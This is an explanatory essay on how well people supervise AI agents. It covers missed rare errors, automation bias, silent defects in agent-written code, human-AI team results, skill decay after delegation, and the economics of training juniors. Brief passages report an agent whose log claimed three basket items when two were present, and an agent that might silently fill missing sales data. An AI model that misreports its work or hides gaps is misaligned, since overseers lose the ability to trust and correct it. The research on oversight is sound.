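Few supervisors watch an agent the way Mackworth's observers watched the dial. Most of the developers interviewed in 2025 just waited for the result, so the rarity of errors is likely to affect them more than the length of the watch. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

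Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe had expert readers examine the same mammograms in two settings. The readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets are rare. They separated sensitivity, a person's ability to tell a target from everything else, from the criterion, the amount of evidence the person wants before reporting one. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, but it made people demand much more evidence. The size of this shift is uncertain because smaller studies tended to report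 larger effects.

### Two hundred invoices

Suppose an agent processes 200 supplier invoices a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and a supervisor reviews them all. The table shows how many errors she misses each day if she catches 90% or 50% of them, before and after the firm switches to an agent that makes a quarter as many errors.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong invoices | Missed if she catches 90% | Missed if she catches 50% |
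|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With the first agent, the supervisor misses two errors in a five-day week if she catches 90% of them, and ten if she catches 50%. The better agent cuts the number she misses by three-quarters if she stays equally alert. But if her detection rate falls from 90% to 50% because errors have become so rare, she misses 2.5 a week, slightly more than the two she missed with the first agent.

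False alarms give her a reason to become less suspicious. Suppose she also wrongly suspects 5% of the correct invoices. With the first agent, she investigates about ten good invoices for every 3.6 bad ones, so roughly one suspicion in four is justified. With the better agent, one in twelve is. After a few weeks of chasing suppliers about invoices that were fine, most people would start letting doubtful ones through.

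Whether better agents lead to more missed errors depends on how much detection rates fall as errors become rarer. In the experiment with the photographs, the miss rate rose only about fourfold when tools became 50 times rarer, so people missed far fewer tools in total. The trade-off looks worse when targets are extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If those rates held at the two thresholds, players who saw 10,000 displays would miss 8 of 100 more common items and 11 of 15 rarer ones. This comparison is rough because each group covers a range of frequencies, but it suggests that making agents more reliable could do little to reduce missed errors.

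All these experiments involve searching pictures, and reading an invoice or a contract may be different. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each trial whether they were right, and supervisors seldom find out so quickly. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead counted more things as targets once real targets became scarce. A supervisor might similarly start sending back work over trivial faults.

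Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether their thoughts had drifted. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. Under this explanation, a supervisor misses an error because she is thinking about something else, not because she weighs the evidence and dismisses it.

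### Automation bias

An alert supervisor who is looking at the right thing can still accept a wrong answer because a machine gave it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Their accuracy was about 80% when the suggestions were correct but fell to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong, even though the images gave them the evidence they needed to disagree. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

 

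Something similar happens with agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, the study described earlier for its new display, the researchers first watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked it to put a pizza in an online basket. The agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, although the basket on the screen contained two. In later tests, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by pointing to the agent's "reasonable" process. When the researchers compared three designs for summarising the agent's work, people found the fewest errors with the one that emphasised process most.

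Approving bad work can also do harm after the task is over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers use people's responses to train later models. The bad work may then become an example of what people want.

### Out of the loop

The manual operators Bainbridge described would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn what the process was doing and what it was likely to do next. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system doesn't have this knowledge and must act on very little information. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem in 1995. It can affect a supervisor who is neither bored nor too trusting, because she still doesn't know the situation.

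The 12 people with the browser agent ran three tasks at once, so they often returned to a task after the agent had made progress they hadn't seen. One participant said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together made errors in one of nine attempts at ordering pizza, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The study can't separate the effect of being out of the loop from automation bias or the difficulty of the tasks, and today's agents would presumably make fewer of these mistakes.

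Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Bainbridge noted that an automatic controller may compensate for a failing part, so the readings look normal until the controller can no longer do so. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Similarly, if an agent fills in one branch's missing sales using another's, a supervisor who reads only the finished report will not see the gap.

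Some problems appear only across many outputs. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while periodic reviews of overall patterns would be too coarse and too late. The agent's polite refusals to students might each be reasonable, but after a term the leader could discover that she has met none of them.

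### Errors that look fine

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how people miss an agent's errors. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automated checks in two, and contained a "silent defect" that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

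Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't expose this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of them never ran a test that could have revealed the defect:

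| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only a generic check, such as asking the agent to review its code | 23 |
| Checked for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never had evidence of the defect. The agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, so rarity can't explain this. Programming knowledge seems to have mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who seldom did.

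Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect, so this doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants catch the defects they missed.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They may have become more suspicious or simply had more practice.

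Detection rates in a real job could be higher, because developers know their own projects and have more to lose. One participant said that these tasks felt low-stakes. Rates could also be lower, because an agent at work is right much more often than this one was and real projects are much larger. Results also varied by defect, with participants fixing one 8% of the time and another 75% of the time.

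### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them

Supervisors affect quality both by catching errors and by changing work that was right. Experiments that compare a person alone, an AI alone and the two together capture both effects. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

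Person and AI together beat the person alone by 0.64 but lost to the better of the two by 0.23. An employer who compares staff with and without AI would therefore see an improvement, while one who compares the AI with and without staff might see a loss. The combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when that was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI.

One research team used the same set-up for several tasks, which makes the difference easier to see:

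| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at spotting the AI's mistakes. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had little basis for choosing between their own judgment and the AI's.

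These were earlier systems, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the AI gave advice and a person decided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, so it was unclear whether the loss was disappearing.

Newer evidence suggests that people working with AI still do worse than the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments with generative AI, and had covered 420 papers by October 2026. The combination beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, so the estimate of the shortfall rests on a small part of the data. The researchers checked samples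 of only 30 papers at each stage. Their baseline is also slightly too strict, because the higher of two measured scores tends to overstate true performance. The analysis covers any joint work with generative AI, so it is weak evidence about supervising agents in particular.

In an experiment with earlier AI, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI of differing quality to help them judge CVs. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, those with the better AI read the CVs less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. This could be automation bias, but it could also be a rational decision to check less.

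Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, even when the predictions were right. Telling staff to trust the AI more would help these radiologists but make Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who made the opposite mistake, perform worse.

### When people add accuracy

People can improve on a good AI system if they have knowledge it lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several other agents. The agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. In two of the experiments, the person caught about as many of the others' errors as the lead agent did. The person's catches made up 18% of all corrections in both, and the lead agent's made up 18% in one and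 22% in the other. In the third experiment, the person's catches made up 8% and the lead agent's 25%. The study counts only errors that someone caught, so it can't show how many the whole team missed.

In *AutoAnalysis*, human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways too. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier suggestion that AI should do only the parts it is clearly better at, rather than the person and the AI each making the whole decision and the person then choosing between the two.

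Time helps supervisors catch errors only if they know how to use it. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading the code and thinking about what could go wrong. A manager measuring activity would have had trouble telling them from people doing nothing.

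### When intervening makes the work worse

The supervisor with the 200 invoices wrongly suspected 5% of the correct ones. This only wasted time, because she found out that they were fine. Suppose instead that she still catches 90% of the errors but replaces every invoice she suspects with her own version, which is right 80% of the time.

A supervisor checks 200 invoices from each of two agents. With the agent that gets 2% wrong, she repairs 2.9 of the four errors but spoils two good invoices, so about three errors remain. With the agent that gets 0.5% wrong, she repairs 0.7 errors but also spoils two good invoices, which leaves more than two errors where there was one. Her skill is the same in both cases, but her review reduces the first agent's errors and adds to the second's. She would do less damage if she rechecked her changes and found the cases where the original was right.

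Bainbridge cites an early case in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), collaboration can fail when people intervene needlessly or when they don't step in after the AI meets an unfamiliar case.

A supervisor who is worse than the agent on average may still be better on some invoices. For example, she may know that a supplier phoned yesterday to cancel an order, which the agent has no record of. In that case she should overrule the agent, even if the agent does better than she does on the rest.

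## What delegation does to the skills of the person who delegates

The supervisor who knew about the cancelled order could overrule the agent because she still talked to suppliers and understood the invoices. After a year of leaving the invoices to the agent, she may have become worse at processing them, and a colleague who joined during that year may never have learned how. Both may also get better at the new skill of instructing agents and judging their work.

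Each of these effects needs a different kind of study. To detect decay, researchers have to take people who already have the skill and test them without AI, before and after a period of AI use. To detect a failure to form a skill, they have to compare learners who had AI with learners who didn't, again testing both groups without it. To detect new skills, they would have to test how well people direct or check an AI system, which few studies do.

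The quality of work done with AI is a poor guide to the skill of the person who did it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the tutor. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam.

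Fan points out that AI companies' records have the same gap. Anthropic has published analyses of more than four million conversations, which show what people ask for and what they get, but not what they can do by themselves afterwards.

### Learning a new tool with an AI assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested the abilities someone needs to supervise a coding agent. The participants were 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some worked without AI, while others had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could read their code and write the correct solution if asked. Everyone then took a 25-minute quiz without AI. They knew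 the quiz was coming, but the researchers had encouraged them to work as quickly as possible.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary of the trial gives the difference as 17%, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coding group's score. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask why a piece of code is wrong. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the hand-coding group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which partly explains why the AI group was not much faster.

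Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the AI | People | Time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or verify their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
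| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows scored 33% on average. The 12 in the bottom three rows, who used the AI to understand the code, averaged 69%, about the same as those who coded by hand. However, they saved only one to three minutes. Only full delegation saved substantial time, and its score was 39%.

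People in two of the patterns let the AI write the code and differed only in whether they then asked about it. Those who asked scored 86%, and those who didn't scored 39%. But that comparison rests on six people, and nobody assigned them to a pattern, so those who asked may have been more curious or better programmers. The overall gap of 17 points doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned who could use the AI.

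The trial detects a failure to learn something new over about half an hour. It can't show whether the engineers would have caught up after a month with Trio or whether their existing Python skills declined.

### What the other trials add

The loss in Shen and Tamkin's trial is fairly typical. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI, but once it was gone they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked without it. According to Fan, the harm mostly affected those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

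In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, those who worked without AI scored 53% on a quiz about their own work, compared with 41% for those who used it. Immediately after the session, 85% of the first group accurately recalled a line of their own code, but only 48% of the second did. The gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users had probably taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten it faster.

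Some studies have found that using AI helps learning or does it no harm. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay with or without AI, then take tests without it. The students who had used AI scored higher, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gains faded for those who had the AI write for them. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no sign of harm after researchers removed the assistant, and a modest benefit for less-educated participants. But the follow-up questions were about the task participants had just finished, so they tested memory more than skill.

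These findings fit together if the outcome depends on which part of the thinking the person still does. A student who saves an hour of typing benefits only if they spend it reading. Learning research gives a reason to expect this. Practice that makes people remember things and correct their own mistakes feels harder, but it often produces more durable learning. Fan calls this explanation unproven, since researchers have randomised the kind of help people get and not how much thinking they do. In another trial in Fan's survey, 968 participants practised empathic communication, doing all the work themselves while the AI only gave feedback. They improved by about one standard deviation, a very large effect.

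Most of this evidence comes from chat assistants and tasks that last an hour or less. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and people's abilities, lists many studies that used a single task, tested participants immediately afterwards or relied only on their own impressions. Fan cites another review of 56 studies, of which only 21% had enough participants to meet the minimum standard for detecting an effect. Fregosi, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Human Agency and Skill in AI-Supported Work*, note that researchers rarely track workers' skills over long periods of real AI use.

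The few longer studies tend to suggest harm but are harder to interpret. In one trial that Fan describes, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. Fan also describes an online learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones, which is roughly what would happen if many students were copying. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, found that newer users practise in a way that resembles AI-assisted work, but couldn't establish that AI was the cause.

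### Experienced doctors without their AI

Evidence of skill decay has to come from experienced people, since students haven't yet acquired the skill. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies. They look through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals judge them partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The centres used the software only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

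Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patient differences such as age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

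The doctors were not part of an experiment on deskilling, and every centre got the AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused some of the fall. The later group of patients was slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and had more men, which raises it. For more than a third of the examinations, the records don't give the reason. Budzyń and colleagues warn of selection bias and confounding, meaning that the two groups of examinations may differ in ways the analysis missed.

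Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. The doctors may have got used to a box appearing around anything suspicious and looked less actively when none did. This would look the same as lost ability in the data, but doctors could probably correct a lapse of attention faster than rebuild a skill.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp (growth) of 5 mm or more.

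| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Their detection rate afterwards was higher than before, but the increase disappears once Pedersen and colleagues adjust for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase. The study therefore found no lasting gain or loss in their skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, which makes the result less certain.

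The trial is weaker evidence against skill decay in experienced doctors than it first seems. Its margin of error runs from a rise of about two points to a fall of about five, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. AI also didn't help these doctors find more, so they may never have relied on it. The two studies also counted different things. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the growths doctors missed may mostly have been small, and the Norwegian trial wouldn't have counted many of those. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so a difference between rival research groups is unlikely to explain the results.

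Medical evidence on skill decay is still limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study's results as reassuring about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Outside medicine, some claims of skill decay rely on people's assessments of their own abilities. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times and interpreted their answers about solving and verifying problems as signs of skill erosion. But the surveys measured confidence, which might fall after people watch an AI solve hard problems even if their skills haven't declined.

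In both countries, the doctors still guided the camera and looked at every image themselves. An analyst who hands an agent the whole monthly report gives up far more practice, so the skills of people who supervise agents could decline more than in either study. No study has yet tested how well experienced workers perform without AI before and after months of supervising agents.

### Three ways of working and the skills they build

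Delegation can also teach people something. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe an experiment by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and others in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem. They had to recommend one of several brands and write a memo to the chief executive. All had the same tool and the same instructions, and the researchers examined nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it. The consultants fell into three groups:

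| Style | Share | How they worked | Skills they built, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Used AI throughout, split up the task, argued with its answers | Skill in using AI |
| Centaurs | 14% | Ran the analysis themselves and used AI for selected parts | Knowledge of the business subject |
| Self-automators | 27% | Gave AI the data and instructions, accepted the result with few changes | Neither |

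Centaurs recommended the right brand most often, and both centaurs and cyborgs wrote more persuasive memos than self-automators. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, as guides to using AI often recommend, and were persuaded by its confident justification of a wrong answer. Kellogg told MIT Sloan that, unlike centaurs, cyborgs weren't building subject knowledge, but "they were learning another valuable skill".

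The claims about skill have much weaker support than the claims about performance. Candelon and colleagues graded consultants' work with AI but did not test what they could do afterwards without it. Consultants who used AI to learn about an unfamiliar industry probably learned something, but a single task can't show whether they retained it. The consultants also chose their own styles of working with AI, so the centaurs may have been the strongest analysts to begin with. If so, telling a self-automator to work like a centaur might help less than the results suggest.

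Skill at using AI may also depend on the skills of doing the work yourself more than it replaces them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers caught far more defects than beginners, but frequent delegators had no such advantage. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted, delegated and skimmed the result. If using AI well does depend on the older skills, someone who gives them up to concentrate on directing agents could get worse at directing agents too.

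### Whether checking keeps a skill alive

A supervisor who reads an agent's work carefully still sees the accounts, code or invoices every day, and this might be enough practice to keep her skills. Aviation researchers have studied the same question because airline pilots have supervised automation for decades.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off its automation piece by piece. Their hand-eye skills, scanning the instruments and handling the controls, were mostly intact, even though only two of the 16 ever flew with all the relevant aids off to stay in practice. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step of the route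 or noticing that an instrument had failed.

An older study found the same split in pilots who had stopped flying altogether. In 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, kept them on the ground for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills lasted well, but their ability to recall procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations deteriorated significantly.

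The 747 pilots had all watched the automation do the thinking tasks, but some had kept those skills better than others. Casner and colleagues asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew without the aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more with the automation on did worse on the thinking tasks with it off. This suggests that supervision can preserve a skill if the supervisor keeps following the problem, though weaker skills may also make the problem harder to follow.

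Under airline procedures, crews are supposed to make their own rough calculation of where to begin the descent as well as monitor the flight computer's. An analyst could do the same by estimating a month's total before she opens the agent's report. She would then do a small part of the task while checking it, and could notice if her estimates were getting worse.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, the closest test with AI agents, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly, and they could accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered 12 questions about their own code without seeing it in full. They then had 20 minutes to add features, with just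 the restricted chatbot to help. Only 16% had expected this second task.

The agent users finished the game faster than the chatbot users and met more of its requirements, but they understood their code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did little better at adding features, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse at this.

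Some agent users had reviewed the changes much more carefully than others:

| How students reviewed the agent's changes | Students | Score on questions about their code | Score on a quiz taken beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let changes through by sending the next instruction | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Edited or rejected changes | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all changes with one click | 20 | 66% | 67% |
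| Accepted changes file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

Some students appear in more than one row. Those who went through the code file by file understood the most, though part of their lead may come from having known more at the start. Even they scored lower than the average student who had written the code. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the present ways of reviewing may never replace writing, which is a strong conclusion to draw from seven people in one session with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The questions also tested whether students understood one particular program, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean weak programming skill.

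Still, there is good reason to expect that people learn less from checking work than from doing it. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors about the Trio concepts in the quiz, and the researchers think that solving them taught debugging. A supervisor gets less of this practice. Suppose an analyst who reconciles accounts by hand traces ten discrepancies a month. An agent then takes over and resolves all but one of them correctly each month. Even if she catches every mistake, she works through 12 discrepancies a year instead of 120. Careful checking may therefore not be enough practice, particularly as agents improve and leave fewer mistakes to fix.

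She could get more practice by also working through the agent's nine correct answers, but she would lose some of the time she saved. Ma and colleagues found this trade-off among their 20 professionals, where the ways of working that preserved people's understanding tended to reduce task completion.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

It often makes sense to let a skill lapse. All 16 of the 747 pilots had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it, because the flight computer normally handles navigation. Anthropic expects remembering the exact wording of programming commands to matter less as AI writes more code. One student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the program. Balepur and colleagues accept that someone who makes a personal website for fun may not need to understand it.

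The student's question has a good answer only if somebody has to check the program, repair it or carry on without the AI. A programmer who forgets a command can look it up in seconds, and the program usually fails visibly if she gets it wrong. If she can no longer work out why a program gives wrong results, she can ask another AI system, but she has little basis for judging its answer. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the AI users fell furthest behind in debugging, a skill a supervisor can't easily do without.

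The harm from losing a skill also depends on how quickly the person would have to take over. If the flight computer fails in the air, the pilot has minutes to work out where the aircraft is, so a loss of skill could be dangerous. An analyst whose agent is unavailable may have a week to relearn a reconciliation, with last month's report as a guide, so the same loss could be just a nuisance.

In medicine, how much a loss of skill matters also depends on how often the AI is off. According to Budzyń and colleagues, 20 randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. If the AI were always on and continued to help that much, patients might be better off even if their doctors had become worse without it. When it was off, a loss like the one in Poland would leave more patients with undetected growths.

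Some jobs won't need a person who can take over. If an agent sorts a company's incoming mail well and a misplaced letter does little harm, nobody has to stay good at sorting mail. Candelon and colleagues would reserve full delegation for truly routine tasks like this, where the company doesn't need anyone to develop the skill. The monthly report is only partly routine. The analyst can forget how to format the tables or write the formulas, but she has to be able to judge how the report should treat the legal settlement.

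## How hiring, training and pay change when agents do entry-level work

An analyst who can judge how to treat a legal settlement probably learned to do so through years of paid, routine work, such as reconciling accounts, and from the people who corrected her. Agents now take over this work. A company that gives it to an agent still has its trained analysts, but it has less reason to hire beginners who could later replace them.

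### The training bargain

Employers have little reason to pay for general training, which teaches skills that are also useful at other firms. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that a rival can hire the worker once the training is over. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano asks why Goldman Sachs would spend millions on training analysts if JPMorgan could later hire them. Trainees benefit and could pay for the training themselves, but they rarely have the money, and employers can't rely on their promises to pay later.

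Routine work avoids this problem because trainees do work worth more than their pay, so the employer recovers the cost of training them before they can leave. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year associate's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour.

Suppose a junior analyst produces work worth $90,000 a year, earns $60,000 and takes up $20,000 of his seniors' time. The firm is $10,000 ahead in his first year, so it loses nothing if he leaves. If an agent does two-thirds of his work for almost nothing, his remaining work is worth $30,000, and the firm loses $50,000 a year on him until he can do harder work. A rival may hire him at that point.

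Trainees compensate employers for training with extra effort as well as low wages. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship* (Fudenberg and Rayo, 2017), the employer's best contract has the apprentice work for little or no pay and harder than is efficient. The employer also has to ration the teaching, since a trainee who can leave at any time stays only because he expects to learn more (Garicano and Rayo, 2013, *Relational Knowledge Transfers*).

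### When AI takes the work that pays for training

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, add AI to this bargain. AI can do the work of anyone whose knowledge is below a certain level, so a trainee below that level has nothing to pay with. AI may also make fully trained people more productive, which makes the training more valuable. Rayo described this to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) as a race between the two effects. The expertise leverage ratio measures who is winning:

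output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

If this ratio is above Euler's number *e*, about 2.72, careers are certain to be viable, meaning at least as profitable as before AI arrived. An earlier version of the paper divided by the output of AI working alone, and Kellogg Insight's article uses that definition.

A simplified version of the model shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained person produces $300,000 a year, output is proportional to knowledge, and everyone discounts the future at 10% a year. The senior can teach as fast as she likes and keeps everything the trainee produces during training.

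If the expert taught the trainee everything on the first day, he would leave on the second. At any point, he weighs leaving with what he knows against staying until he knows everything. At 10% a year, money grows by a factor of *e* in ten years, so with ten years to go, a career with full knowledge is worth only 1/*e* as much to him as it will be when he gets there. She can therefore teach him enough to produce 300/*e*, or about 110, and he will still stay. His knowledge then has to grow by 10% a year.

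Longer training gives the trainer more years of the novice's output, but she has to start him at a lower level or he will leave. At a discount rate of 10%, the best length for her is ten years. The table shows what happens when AI sets a minimum level for a novice to be useful. The last two columns give the present value of the arrangement.

| Expertise leverage ratio | Output needed to beat AI | Trainee's starting output | Length of training | Value to the senior | Value to the trainee |
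|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 10 years | 1,104 | 1,104 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 6.9 years | 1,040 | 1,500 |
| 1.2 | 250 | 250 | 1.8 years | 456 | 2,500 |

At a ratio of 3, the senior would have started the trainee at 110 anyway, which is enough to beat AI, so nothing changes. At a ratio of 2, a trainee who can produce 110 is no use to her. She has to bring him up to 150 immediately, which leaves her less knowledge to sell him in return for his work. She also can't spread the rest over ten years, because a trainee who can already produce 150 would leave rather than wait that long. The training shortens to 6.9 years, the time it takes to get from 150 to 300 at 10% a year.

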